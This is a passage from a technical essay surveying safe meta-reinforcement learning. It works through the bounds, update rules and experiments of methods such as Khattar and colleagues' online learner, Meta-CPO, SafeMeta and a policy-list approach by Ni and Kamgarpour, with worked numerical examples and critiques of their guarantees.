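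The solver cannot change the distance from which it starts, but the online learner can. After each task it treats the distance as a loss and moves the starting policy a little in the direction that would have reduced it, a procedure called online gradient descent. Its average loss over $T$ tasks splits into two parts. One is its regret, the amount by which it did worse than the best fixed starting policy in hindsight, and this shrinks as tasks accumulate. The other is the loss of that best fixed policy:

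$$D^{*2}=\min_{\phi}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu_t^*}\big[D_{KL}(\pi_t^*\,\|\,\phi)\big]$$

Khattar and colleagues call $D^{*2}$ task similarity, although a small value means that the tasks are similar. It measures how close the tasks' solutions are, not how alike their dynamics or costs are. If one action is best in 95 per cent of tasks and a second in the rest, the best starting policy chooses them with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, and $D^{*2}$ is about 0.20. If each is best in half the tasks, $D^{*2}$ is about 0.69.

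Suppose first that the agent learns the true best policy after each task and knows $D^*$ in advance. With a suitable learning rate, the average loss of reward and the average constraint violation then both satisfy

$$\bar R\le \mathcal O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{T}+D^{*2}}\right)$$

Seeing more tasks removes the first term under the root but not the second, so an agent still needs many updates on each task when the tasks are dissimilar.

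### Replacing the unknown best policy with data

In practice the agent isn't given the best policy, so Khattar and colleagues substitute the policy $\hat\pi_t$ that CRPO returned. They then need to know how often that policy visits each state. The agent's data don't measure this directly, because they come from all the policies it ran during the task.

DualDICE, a method from Nachum and colleagues (2019), corrects for this by estimating the ratio

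$$\omega(s,a)=\frac{d^{\hat\pi_t}(s,a)}{d^{\mathcal D_t}(s,a)}$$

between how often $\hat\pi_t$ would take action $a$ in state $s$ and how often the pair occurs in the recorded data $\mathcal D_t$. If the final policy would be at the edge of a hole in 1 per cent of its steps, but 5 per cent of the records come from there, each of those records counts one fifth. Older corrections multiply one ratio for every step of an episode, and the product can vary enormously. On a small grid the online learner's starting policy becomes a weighted average of earlier solutions, in which a policy counts for more at the states it visits often.

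The substitution introduces an error $\varepsilon_t$ with three sources: $\hat\pi_t$ visits different states from the best policy, it acts differently in them, and DualDICE is inexact. With $\bar\varepsilon$ for the average of these errors over the tasks and $\hat D^*$ for the similarity of the policies actually learned, the bound becomes

$$\bar R\le \mathcal O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{1/\sqrt T+\bar\varepsilon+\hat D^{*2}}{M}}\right)$$

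Learning over tasks is now slower. After 10,000 tasks, $1/\sqrt T$ is 0.01, while $\log T/T$ would be below 0.001. The average error $\bar\varepsilon$ falls with more updates per task, down to the error DualDICE leaves, but it need not shrink with more tasks. The bound on $\varepsilon_t$ contains an increasing function of $1/\sqrt M$ whose shape depends on the problem, so a designer cannot use the theorem to determine how many updates are enough.

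The learning rate in this result also depends on $\hat D^*$, which the agent can compute only after the last task. A second run of online gradient descent solves this problem by treating the single-task bound as a function of the learning rate and adjusting the rate after every task.

### When the tasks drift

A fixed starting policy makes little sense if the tasks change over time, as they would for a robot whose joints wear. Khattar and colleagues therefore also compare the online learner with a moving reference $\psi_1,\dots,\psi_T$ and replace task similarity with what they call task-relatedness:

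$$V_\psi^2=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu_t^*}\big[D_{KL}(\pi_t^*\,\|\,\psi_t)\big]$$

A reference that follows the best policies closely makes $V_\psi$ small, but the online learner then has to track its movement. The bound therefore also depends on the reference's path length $\mathcal P_T=\sum_t\|\psi_t-\psi_{t-1}\|$ or the sum of the squared steps, whichever gives the smaller bound. If the reference moves by 0.01 between tasks, its path length over 1,000 tasks is about 10, while the squared steps add up to only 0.1. Slow drift thus adds little to the bound per task, but large jumps between tasks can cancel the benefit of earlier experience.

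Khattar and colleagues conclude that with adaptive learning rates the bound falls in proportion to $M^{-3/4}T^{-1/2}$, which is faster than in the static case. This rate appears to come from an algebra mistake. The proof averages the single-task bounds. If every task starts at the same distance from its best policy, all $T$ bounds are equal, so their average does not shrink as $T$ grows. In the appendix, the step that picks the best learning rate seems to include the second term of the single-task bound only once, although it occurs in all $T$ tasks. With all $T$ included, the bound still improves when tasks are related, but it falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt M$, no faster than in the static case.

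### What a small average allows

The average violation can be small even when the violation on a rare task is large, as happened with the insulin patients, and the single-task bound gives the weakest guarantee for unusual tasks. If one action is best in 95 per cent of tasks and the learning rate is set to suit the average, the limit on the violation in a rare task is about 8 times the average limit and 13 times the limit in a common task, because the starting policy is much further from the rare task's solution. These are upper limits, so the real violations may be smaller.

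The starting policy is not itself constrained. The online learner only brings it close to earlier solutions, and an average of policies that were each feasible on their own task can be infeasible on every one of those tasks. For the delivery robot and its two corridors, the starting policy with the smallest average distance to the earlier solutions goes left with probability 0.95, which gives an expected cost of 9.5 in task B, where the budget is 1. The theory also requires the starting policy to give every action, including dangerous ones, at least some small probability $\varrho$ in every state, because the KL divergence is infinite if the best policy uses an action that the starting policy never takes. With $\varrho=0.01$ and one dangerous action available at each of 100 steps, the starting policy takes a dangerous action at least once in 63 per cent of episodes.

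The bound is also too large to guarantee safety during a short adaptation, though the theorem does describe how violations scale with experience and similarity. On a four-by-four grid with four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, a solver that starts from random behaviour and uses the best learning rate has a limit of about 600 after 8 updates. The discounted cost of an episode cannot exceed 10, so this limit excludes nothing. Reducing it to 1 takes about 2.8 million updates, or about 400,000 from a start at a distance of 0.20.

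Whether the method works in a few updates is therefore a matter for experiment, and Khattar and colleagues ran theirs in four simulated environments:

- Frozen Lake, a grid on which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole, with 10 tasks
- Acrobot, a two-link swinging arm that must not swing in forbidden directions, with 50 tasks
- the half-cheetah, which has to run at a given speed with its head near a given height, with 100 tasks
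- a humanoid that has to walk in a given direction with its arms near given angles, with 250 tasks

The experiments used one set of similar tasks and one of dissimilar tasks in each environment. The similar lakes, for instance, differed from the first in a single cell. All methods used CRPO on the test task but started from different policies: a random one, the solution to another task, or a plain average of earlier policies. Testing lasted 8 updates of 5 episodes each on Frozen Lake and 5 updates on Acrobot.

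When tasks were dissimilar, Khattar and colleagues' method reached high reward and low violations sooner than the alternatives. On Acrobot, starting from another task's solution also earned high reward but did not satisfy both constraints. When the lake or arm tasks were similar, reusing an old solution did about as well as the full method. This fits the theory, since a single starting point is then close to every task's solution. Simply averaging policy parameters did badly on the half-cheetah and the humanoid even when the tasks were similar. Khattar and colleagues suggest that averaging makes policies for different tasks interfere with each other.

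These comparisons isolate the value of a good start fairly well because they use the same solver throughout. However, they measure how quickly a method comes to satisfy its constraints, so they allow violations in the first updates. Khattar and colleagues leave zero constraint violation to future work. In a passage on fairness constraints, they add that reducing violations during initial deployment may require additional measures, such as pessimistic estimates or offline learning. They also list the reliance on CRPO as a limitation. They make a narrow claim to priority, describing the framework as the first to handle non-convex, noisy CMDPs within tasks while exploiting the relations between tasks.

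### Differentiating through a constrained step

The online learner never asks how a change in the starting policy would alter the result of adaptation. It only moves the start closer to earlier results. Cho and Sun compute that effect directly. Their method, Meta-CPO, draws a batch of tasks, copies the starting weights $\theta$ for each task $i$ as $\phi_i^0$, and makes $K$ updates with constrained policy optimisation (CPO). Each update solves

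$$\begin{aligned}\phi_i^{k+1}=\arg\max_{\phi}\;& g^\top(\phi-\phi_i^k)\\ \text{subject to}\;& \tfrac12(\phi-\phi_i^k)^\top H(\phi-\phi_i^k)\le\delta\\ & b+a^\top(\phi-\phi_i^k)\le 0\end{aligned}$$

The vectors $g$ and $a$ are the estimated gradients of reward and cost, and $b$ is the current expected cost minus the budget. The first constraint is the trust region. Its left side uses the matrix $H$ to approximate the KL divergence between the old and new policies, and $\delta$ is the limit on that approximation. The second constraint is the straight-line approximation of the cost that took the delivery robot over its budget. Cho and Sun add a backtracking line search to catch such errors. It shortens the step until the estimated cost and the policy change are both within their limits, so its reliability depends on how accurate the estimates are.

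The outer loop then looks for starting weights that maximise the average reward of the adapted policies $\phi_i^K$ while keeping their average cost within the limit. By the chain rule, and leaving out transposes, the gradient of the average reward $F$ over $N$ tasks is

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\prod_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{d\phi_i^{k+1}}{d\phi_i^{k}}\right)g(\phi_i^K)$$

Each factor of the product is the derivative of an ordinary gradient step in MAML, and of the solution to an optimisation problem in Meta-CPO. Meta-CPO computes this derivative with differentiable convex programming, which Agrawal and colleagues introduced for neural networks in 2019.

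The solution of a convex problem satisfies a set of equations called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. The gradient of the objective balances the weighted gradients of the constraints, and any constraint that does not limit the solution has a weight of zero. Differentiating these equations gives a linear system for how the solution changes with $g$, $a$ and $b$. All three depend on $\phi_i^k$, so adding up their effects gives the derivative that the product needs. The outer update is itself a CPO step that uses $dF/d\theta$ and the matching gradient of the average cost.

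A policy with a single weight $w$ shows why the derivative matters. Suppose that its reward rises with $w$, its expected cost is $w^2$, and the budget is 1. If the linearised cost limits the step, the update moves $w$ to

$$w'=w+\frac{1-w^2}{2w}$$

Starting from 0.5 it ends at 1.25, where the true cost is 1.56. From 0.6 it ends at 1.13, with a cost of 1.28. Raising the start therefore lowers the cost after adaptation, since the straight line is a better approximation closer to the budget. If the trust region limits the step instead, the update adds a fixed amount to $w$, and raising the start raises the cost. An outer loop that ignored the cost constraint in its derivative would move this starting weight the wrong way. (The numbers leave out the line search, which would shorten both steps.)

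### What Meta-CPO promises and what the tests show

Cho and Sun argue that each meta-update leaves performance at least as good as before, and that the same reasoning applies to the cost. Their argument includes the claim that, for suitable step sizes, the new starting policy does at least as well as the adapted policies on average. If this refers to the starting policy before adaptation, it cannot hold in general. Suppose one task rewards going left and another rewards going right, and the starting policy chooses each direction half the time. A small update raises the probability of the correct choice to 0.6 in each task, so the adapted policies succeed 60 per cent of the time. No single policy can exceed 50 per cent on average over the two tasks.

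The implementation also departs from the theory. Cho and Sun's differentiable programming library cannot handle many parameters, so they replace the KL trust region with an ordinary distance between weights. Equal changes in weights can have very different effects on behaviour. If an action has probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$, raising $w$ from 0 to 1 increases the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising $w$ from −5 to −4 increases it only from 0.007 to 0.018. Cho and Sun acknowledge that the replacement can compromise the guarantee of steady improvement, and they take several local steps to reduce this risk. They also report unstable performance on high-dimensional tasks and under external disturbances. Their policy network is tiny by current standards, with two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units.

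They tested Meta-CPO in three simulated environments built with the Safety Gym library, with test tasks drawn from outside the training ranges.

| Environment | Task | Training range | Test range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | Run in a circle without leaving a safe region | Radius 1.0–1.5 | Radius 2.0–2.5 |
| Car-Circle-Hazard | Drive in a circle, stay in the region and avoid hazards | Radius 0.7–1.0, 3–7 hazards | Radius 1.2–1.5, 7–12 hazards |
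| Point-Button | Touch the goal button and avoid other buttons and hazards | 3–6 buttons and 3–6 hazards | 6–10 buttons and 6–10 hazards |

Each round of meta-training used five tasks and five local updates per task. The baselines were ordinary CPO, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO, which resembles CPO but has no cost constraint), and a meta-learned version of TRPO. TRPO reached high returns with large violations, and CPO was unstable in the test phase. Meta-CPO adapted quickly and kept its cost within the limit, even on Car-Circle-Hazard, where Cho and Sun lowered the limit from 10 in training to 5 in testing. The other methods failed to handle that change.

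Cho and Sun test generalisation beyond the training ranges and to a tighter budget, which is harder than what most work in this field attempts. But they report the outcomes as curves averaged over three random seeds, and an average curve below the limit does not show how often individual tasks exceeded it. The baselines also do not include a version that makes the same constrained updates but drops the derivative through them. The results therefore support meta-learning with a budget over meta-learning without one, but do not show how much the differentiable programming contributes.

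The limited guarantee on a new task applies to $\phi_i^5$. To reach that policy, the agent must collect episodes with the starting policy and four intermediate ones, and the outer objective doesn't include the costs of these five policies. CPO constrains each intermediate update, so the policies may well improve step by step. But if the starting policy is over the budget, the first batch of episodes is too, and CPO may need several updates to bring the cost down.

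### Replies from later work

Later work mostly kept the learned starting point and tried to make policies safe during adaptation, not only at the end of it. *All-Time Safety and Sample-Efficient Meta Update for Online Safe Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Xu and Zhu, 2025) covers the same setting as Khattar and colleagues, in which tasks arrive in sequence, but aims for safety at all times. Yuan and colleagues assume that each task depends on the one before it. They treat choosing the starting point as a reinforcement learning problem, in which the current task is the state and the starting parameters for the next task are the action. An off-policy algorithm, which can reuse old data, solves this problem with fewer samples. They compare their method with that of Khattar and colleagues on Frozen Lake, Acrobot, the half-cheetah and a one-legged hopping robot.

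Xu and Zhu instead replace the inner optimisation with a closed-form update meant to satisfy the constraint at every step, and they avoid second derivatives in meta-training. They report up to 70 per cent faster training and 50 per cent faster testing on simulated locomotion and navigation tasks.

Li and colleagues object to adapting in the space of policy parameters. They consider the inner optimisation computationally demanding, note that it needs fresh data from the current policy, and argue that the parameters reflect uncertainty about the task only indirectly. The last objection applies particularly to the first episode, because a starting policy has the same weights whether the agent is almost sure which task it faces or has no idea. The agent therefore cannot tell from the weights alone when to be careful.

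## Can every update during adaptation be kept safe?

In theory, every update can be kept safe if the agent starts from a policy that satisfies the safety constraint on the new task and knows the exact value of each action there. Xu and Zhu prove this for a method that later papers call SafeMeta. The method combines an update rule that turns one safe policy into another with a meta-training procedure that supplies the first safe policy. Other groups' results with it range from no violations on a small grid to large violations on simulated robots.

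### An update with an allowance for error

The update rule uses advantages. The reward advantage $A_r(s,a)$ is how much more the agent earns by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following its current policy than by following that policy throughout. The cost advantage $A_c(s,a)$ is the same difference in cost. With an infinite horizon, the expected cost of any new policy $\pi$ follows exactly from the cost advantages of the current policy $\pi_k$:

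$$J_c(\pi)=J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu_\pi,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_c(s,a)\big]$$

where $\nu_\pi$ is how often $\pi$ visits each state. The agent cannot use this formula directly, because it doesn't know which states a new policy will visit until it has run it. It can substitute the states that the current policy visits, at the price of an error that grows with the difference between the two policies. A large enough multiple of the average KL divergence between them, written $\bar D(\pi,\pi_k)$, is an upper limit on that error.

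For a single cost signal, Xu and Zhu's update is equivalent to solving

$$\begin{aligned}\max_{\pi}\;&\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_r(s,a)\big]-\lambda\,\bar D(\pi,\pi_k)\\ \text{subject to}\;&J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_c(s,a)\big]+\lambda_c\,\bar D(\pi,\pi_k)\le d\end{aligned}$$

The constants $\lambda$ and $\lambda_c$ allow for error in reward and cost. CPO's straight-line approximation has no such allowance, which is why the delivery robot went over its budget.

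The guarantees follow from how the problem is set up. If the current policy is within budget, keeping it satisfies the constraint, since its average advantage and its divergence from itself are both zero. The problem therefore has a solution. If $\lambda_c$ is large enough, the left side of the constraint is at least the new policy's true cost, so the new policy is within budget too. The objective is zero for the current policy, so its maximum is at least zero, and with a large enough $\lambda$ the true reward cannot fall. The next update can then start from the new policy, and the same argument applies to every later update.

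Under mild conditions on the constraints, the solution has a closed form:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_k(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A_r(s,a)-u\,A_c(s,a)}{\eta}\right),\qquad \eta=\lambda+(1-\gamma)\,u\,\lambda_c$$

The multiplier $u$ sets the penalty on cost. It is zero if the best step for reward already stays within the cost limit, and otherwise just large enough to keep the step within it. If there are several cost signals, each has its own multiplier. The agent searches only for these few numbers, whereas Meta-CPO solves an optimisation problem over all the policy's weights.

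As an example of the formula, suppose the delivery robot is in task A, where the right corridor has a cost of 10. Its initial policy goes left with probability 0.1, goes right with probability 0.1 and takes the detour with probability 0.8. Its expected cost is therefore 1, which is the whole budget. Each episode is a single decision, so an update has no later states to affect and $\lambda_c$ can be zero. I use $\lambda=4$ for illustration.

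With these numbers, the first update raises the probability of going left from 0.1 to 0.43 and leaves the probability of going right at 0.1. After three updates, the robot goes left 88 per cent of the time, and its expected cost has never exceeded 1. Without the multiplier, the first update would have raised the probability of going right to 0.32 and the expected cost to 3.2.

### A starting policy for the worst task

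The argument needs a first policy that is within budget on a task the agent has not yet met. Xu and Zhu therefore choose the weights $\theta$ of the meta-policy by solving

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal M}\big[J_r(\pi_1)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_\theta)\le d+\delta\;\text{ on every task}$$

where $\pi_1$ is the policy after one update from $\pi_\theta$ on task $\mathcal M$, and $\delta$ is a tolerance that can be zero. Meta-CPO constrains the average cost of the adapted policies. Here the constraint applies to the starting policy, on each task separately, and the update rule extends it to the later policies.

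The objective favors starting policies that adapt well, even if they earn little before adaptation. For the delivery robot with $\lambda=4$, the best feasible starting policy is the one in the example, which takes each corridor with probability 0.1. A starting policy that never went right could not learn to do so in task B, because the update multiplies existing probabilities and so cannot raise a probability of zero.

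Ni and Kamgarpour describe meta-training that always works on the task with the largest violation, so that the constraint is satisfied on every task. Suppose the robot goes left with probability 0.5 and right with probability 0.2, which puts it 1 over budget in task A and 4 over in task B. Training first reduces the left turns, although task B has a probability of only 0.05. Once the two turn probabilities are equal, training alternates between the tasks until both probabilities are at most 0.1. A constraint on the average cost across tasks would mainly reduce the right turns, and it would hold even with the probability of going left still at 0.5 and a cost of 5 in task B.

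This protects unusual tasks but makes results worse on the others. If one insulin patient in a thousand is extremely sensitive, that patient determines the first dose for everyone. The protection also depends on finding the worst task, which a sampled batch may leave out. When tasks vary continuously, the procedure cannot check them all.

The closed form also makes meta-training take less computation, because it avoids the second derivatives that MAML requires. The adapted policy is the network's own output plus a correction computed from advantages, so differentiating it requires only first derivatives of the network. Xu and Zhu call their algorithm Hessian-free because the Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives.

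### What the main theorem trades against what

The main theorem adds a lower bound on reward to the safety guarantee. It sets the allowances to

$$\lambda=\frac{2\gamma\alpha A_r^{\max}}{1-\gamma},\qquad \lambda_c=\frac{2\gamma\alpha A_c^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $A_r^{\max}$ and $A_c^{\max}$ are the largest possible advantages and $\alpha$ is a constant from the analysis. The tolerance is

$$\delta=\frac{4\gamma\alpha A_c^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,R-\epsilon$$

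Here $R$ measures the spread of the task distribution, and the designer picks $\epsilon$ between zero and the value that makes $\delta$ zero. After one update from the best meta-policy, the expected cost then exceeds the budget by at most $\delta$ on every task, and the average reward satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal M}\big[J_r(\pi_1)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal M}\big[J_r(\pi^*_{\epsilon})\big]-\frac{4\gamma\alpha A_r^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon$$

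The policy $\pi^*_\epsilon$ is the best one for the task among those that stay at least $\epsilon$ below the budget, and $\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon$ measures how much the tasks differ on average.

With $\delta=0$, Xu and Zhu guarantee strict safety, but they compare the reward only with that of a cautious policy that leaves part of the budget unused. With $\epsilon=0$, they compare it with the true optimum, but the cost may exceed the budget by the full first term of $\delta$. Since $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ add up to a multiple of $R$, a wider spread of tasks increases at least one of them. The reward bound resembles one that Xu and Zhu (2024) had proved for the unconstrained case in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Universal Policy Adaptation*, which also limited the expected gap to optimal performance over the task distribution.

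With a discount factor of 0.99, the constant $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 39,600. If $\alpha=1$, cost advantages are at most 1 and the discounted budget is 10, strict safety requires $\epsilon=39{,}600\,R$, and no policy can stay that far below the budget unless $R$ is below about 0.00025. Judging from the constants, $R$ appears to be the largest KL divergence between a task's solution and a common policy. If so, a solution that picks an action 51 per cent of the time where the common policy picks it 50 per cent of the time is already close to the limit. The reward bound is therefore vacuous under strict safety for most realistic families of tasks, although the safety guarantee doesn't depend on $R$ being small.

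The allowances also make the updates very small. In the closed form, both parts of $\eta$ grow with the largest advantages. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha=1$, one update can change the odds between two actions by only about 1 per cent, whatever the multiplier. Raising an action's probability from 0.05 to 0.95 against one alternative would take at least 583 updates. An implementation that adapts substantially in 10 or 20 updates must be using smaller allowances, so the proof doesn't cover it, though it may still be safe.

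### How much the agent must already know

Every advantage in the update is defined for the new task, so Ni and Kamgarpour describe Xu and Zhu's guarantee as holding "under the assumption that the test task is known". Read literally, this assumption would make safe adaptation unnecessary, because an agent that knew the task could compute the best feasible policy in simulation before taking any real steps.

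The update requires only the values of the current policy, which is much less than knowing the whole task. Since that policy is safe to run, an agent could in principle run it for as long as necessary to estimate the advantages, make one update, and repeat. This is still demanding for an agent that is supposed to learn quickly, because the current policy rarely takes the actions the agent most needs information about.

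The delivery robot goes right in one episode out of ten on average, so there is a 35 per cent chance that it never does so in ten episodes. If it then estimates the cost of the right corridor as zero, the multiplier is also zero, and the update raises its true expected cost in task A to the 3.2 calculated above. The robot stayed within budget in the earlier example because the formula already specified which corridor is dangerous, which the robot was meant to discover.

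Small errors matter too when the discount factor is close to 1, because the constraint divides the average cost advantage by $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.99$, an average error of 0.01 in the cost advantages can change the predicted cost of the new policy by 1. The prediction also includes any error in the estimate of the current policy's cost, which may take hundreds of episodes to measure well, as the calculation with Hoeffding's inequality showed.

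When states are continuous, the agent has to estimate advantages with a learned network, which can be badly wrong in states with little data. The agent could subtract a margin for these errors from its budget, but it would need to know how large they are. The theorem does not provide this margin, so the safety of an implementation depends on estimates that the proof does not cover.

Some proofs for single-task learning account for estimation error. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, 2025) presents a method that estimates values and gradients from episodes and chooses each update by solving a small convex problem. If each update uses enough episodes (the paper gives an explicit number), updating a safe policy produces another safe policy with at least a prescribed probability. The policies also approach a neighbourhood of a point that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions,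 and this neighbourhood shrinks as the estimates improve. The method has no meta-training, and the paper demonstrates it on a single navigation example. A similar analysis would probably suit SafeMeta's update, but it would require the large numbers of episodes that meta-learning is meant to avoid.

### Xu and Zhu's own experiments

Xu and Zhu tested SafeMeta in six simulated environments. Three are locomotion tasks with a half-cheetah, a humanoid and a one-legged hopper. In the other three, Car-Circle, Point-Button and Point-Circle, a simple robot has to avoid collisions. The baselines were Meta-CPO, a version of MAML with a penalty on cost, and Meta-CRPO, which is probably the method of Khattar and colleagues.

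For the half-cheetah and Point-Circle, Xu and Zhu plot the average reward over the test tasks and the highest cost on any of them, for up to about 15 adaptation steps. The highest cost is a much better measure of safety than the average curves in Cho and Sun's tests, because it shows when even one task goes over the budget. Xu and Zhu report better rewards than the earlier methods and strict compliance with the constraints.

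The savings in computing time mentioned earlier come from using a closed-form solution and not computing the Hessian. The comparison of training times is per iteration, so it does not show how many iterations each method needs. For a robot adapting in a hospital corridor, episodes are scarcer than computing time, and a faster update does not reduce the number of episodes it needs.

### The method in other hands

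Ni and Kamgarpour ran SafeMeta as a baseline on a small grid whose tasks differ only in how often the agent's moves don't go as intended. SafeMeta and every other method in the comparison stayed safe on all ten test tasks. Their own algorithm had about half the regret of the best baseline, so SafeMeta lost at least roughly twice as much reward while learning.

This is a fair test of the update rule, but not of the complete method. All algorithms started from the same feasible policy, which Ni and Kamgarpour had computed for the noisiest possible task, so it is safe on all the others. SafeMeta therefore could not use its own meta-policy, which is meant to make the first updates productive, and this may explain part of its higher regret. The good safety record fits the theorem, since the starting policy was certain to be feasible and an agent can estimate values far more accurately on a board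 of 49 squares than on a walking robot.

Moeini and colleagues found much less favourable results for SafeMeta when they compared it with SCARED, their own method for a network with fixed weights that reads its history. When a half-cheetah or four-legged robot had to run at a speed it had not met in training, SafeMeta earned higher returns as it adapted but did not reduce its violations, and its behaviour didn't change with the cost budget. Moeini and colleagues conclude that updating parameters is not enough to control safety during exploration, and that an agent needs to remember earlier episodes when it chooses its actions.

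*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding* gives some reason to doubt this explanation. It describes its SafeMeta baseline as a closed-form one-step safe adaptation rule, which matches Xu and Zhu's method, but adds a context encoder, a network that summarises the agent's experience. SafeMeta still produced the large violations described earlier, so missing memory is unlikely to be the whole problem. The two papers are not independent confirmation, though, because the second uses the benchmark of the first and builds on SCARED.

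Li and colleagues left optimisation-based methods out of their experiments because these methods did not perform satisfactorily within the interaction budget. This result supports the complaint that such methods need too much data, but without published numbers it is weak evidence about safety.

### Could the tuning be to blame?

Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than a baseline, and every unfavourable result here comes from a paper with a competing method. Moeini and colleagues, however, used Xu and Zhu's original code, optimised the baselines' hyperparameters, and trained SafeMeta for 15,000 iterations of 20 tasks each. The networks had about 205,000 parameters in total. Simple neglect is therefore unlikely to explain their unfavourable result.

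Their settings still differ from the theorem's conditions in ways that could cause the failures. The settings table for SafeMeta and the penalised MAML lists a Lagrangian weight $\lambda$ of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99. If this weight is the $\lambda$ of the update, the theorem covers it only for reward advantages below about 0.005, assuming $\alpha=1$. The table also limits the KL divergence to 0.001. If that limit applied to each of SafeMeta's updates, one update could shift action probabilities by at most 2.2 percentage points on average, and 20 updates by at most 45.

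The amount of data is another possible cause. In the velocity tasks, a training batch contains 1,500 steps, or 20 full episodes of 75 steps, and SCARED's trials also last 20 episodes. If SafeMeta collected a full batch before each update in testing, the first batch would have taken up the whole trial. If it updated after every episode, each update used at most a twentieth of the data in a training batch.

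SafeMeta behaves the same under every budget, even though the budget $d$ appears explicitly in the update problem. Whenever the constraint limits the step, a lower budget raises the multiplier and makes the policy more cautious. The agent's cost estimates may be so poor that the constraint never seems to matter, or its policy may move too little for the difference to show. The policy may also have started over the budget, in which case the problem can have no solution and the behaviour depends on how the code handles that case. This last explanation is a serious possibility in the velocity tasks, where the budgets ranged from 0 to 5, because a budget of zero leaves no margin and a starting policy that is feasible for a budget of 5 may not be feasible for a budget of 1.

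In the benchmark's other environments, the goals and obstacles are near the centre of the map in training but mostly near the edge in testing. The meta-policy is not guaranteed to be feasible there, so failures do not contradict the theorem. This explanation does not apply to the velocity tasks, whose test speeds come from the same range as the training speeds. These tasks are also the closest to Xu and Zhu's own half-cheetah tests, so the difference in results is hard to dismiss. Running the original code on the velocity tasks with one fixed budget, a starting policy known to be feasible and many more episodes per update would show whether poor estimates are the cause. Xu and Zhu do not appear to have replied publicly to these findings.

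## How fast can a task be learned if no unsafe policy may be run?

Xu and Zhu's update keeps every policy safe only if the agent knows the value of each action on the new task, which it can rarely learn from a few episodes. Ni and Kamgarpour avoid this problem by doing more of the work in simulation, where their agent prepares a finite list of policies during meta-training. In deployment, the agent only has to find out which policy on the list suits the new task, using just the total reward and total cost of each episode. They prove in their ICML 2026 paper that the agent can search the list without running an infeasible policy. The number of steps it needs grows with the number of substantially different tasks, and on the hardest families of tasks no algorithm can do much better.

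### Choosing from a prepared list

The method extends policy collection-elimination (PCE), an algorithm for problems without constraints from *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022). In training, PCE samples many tasks, computes a near-optimal policy for each, and evaluates every policy on every sampled task. It keeps a small set of policies that contains a near-optimal one for almost every sampled task. It stores each policy with the reward $v$ that the policy should earn per episode.

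On a new task, PCE runs the policy with the highest stored reward and compares the prediction with what it observes. It discards the policy if, after $n$ episodes with total rewards $G_1,\dots,G_n$,

$$\Big|\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}G_k-v\Big|\;\ge\;4\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4K/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of episodes in the deployment, $\delta$ is an allowed probability of error and $\varepsilon$ is the error left over from training. PCE then moves on to the policy with the next highest stored reward.

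This order works because a policy that matches its prediction is at least about as good as every policy below it on the list, including the one that training prepared for the current task. If a policy falls short of its prediction, PCE can detect this from the data. Ye and colleagues scale rewards so that an episode's expected total is at most 1, and they set $\delta=\varepsilon=1/\sqrt K$. In a deployment of 10,000 episodes, PCE then needs about 144 episodes to discard a policy that earns 0.5 less than predicted. A shortfall of 0.1 takes about 8,400 episodes to detect, but each of those episodes loses less reward.

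The regret over $K$ episodes is at most of order $\sqrt{\mathcal C K}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\mathcal C$ is the smallest number of tasks whose combined probability is at least $1-\delta$. Without training, the usual bound is of order $\sqrt{SAHK}$ for $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode. On a board with 49 squares, four moves and 20 steps, $SAH$ is 3,920. If 20 tasks account for nearly all the probability, training reduces the bound by a factor of 14. Ye and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has regret at least of order $\sqrt{\mathcal C K}$ (or $K$, if that is smaller) on some task distribution.

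They also found that, for some families of tasks, even exact knowledge of the task distribution reduces regret by at most a factor of 16 once the deployment is long enough. This is because what the agent knows from training stays fixed, while it needs more and more information about the particular task to keep making its policy more accurate. Training is therefore most valuable in short deployments.

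PCE would be dangerous for the delivery robot. Its list would contain "go left" and "go right", each with a stored reward of 10, and both corridors pay exactly 10 in both tasks. If PCE began with the left corridor in task B, the reward would always match the prediction, so the robot would keep going left and incur a cost of 10 in every episode. Ni and Kamgarpour describe a variant that also stores the expected cost and checks both. With this variant, the robot would detect its mistake, but only by running the infeasible policy. Over $K$ episodes, the variant's total violation is of order $\sqrt{\mathcal C K}$, plus a term proportional to $\varepsilon K$.

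### What training stores

The list needs more information for safe exploration. Ni and Kamgarpour cover the space of tasks rather than the space of policies, and they count two tasks as neighbours if their rewards, costs, starting states and transition probabilities differ by at most $\varepsilon$.

The training procedure samples $N$ tasks and repeatedly picks the one with the most neighbours not yet covered by earlier picks. It stops picking when at most a fraction $3\delta$ of the sample remains uncovered. If $N$ is too small to reliably estimate how much of the whole distribution the picks cover, the procedure doubles $N$ and starts again.

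Any policy's reward and cost each differ by at most $\varepsilon L$ between two neighbouring tasks (for a discount factor of 0.9, $L$ is 190), so values computed for one task are good predictions for its neighbours. For each picked task, training stores a near-optimal policy, the candidate, with its reward $u$ and constraint value $v$. It also computes one safe policy $\pi_s$ with a margin of at least $\xi$ on every picked task, and stores that policy's reward $u_s$ and constraint value $v_s$ on each. As before, a policy is within the budget when its constraint value is zero or more.

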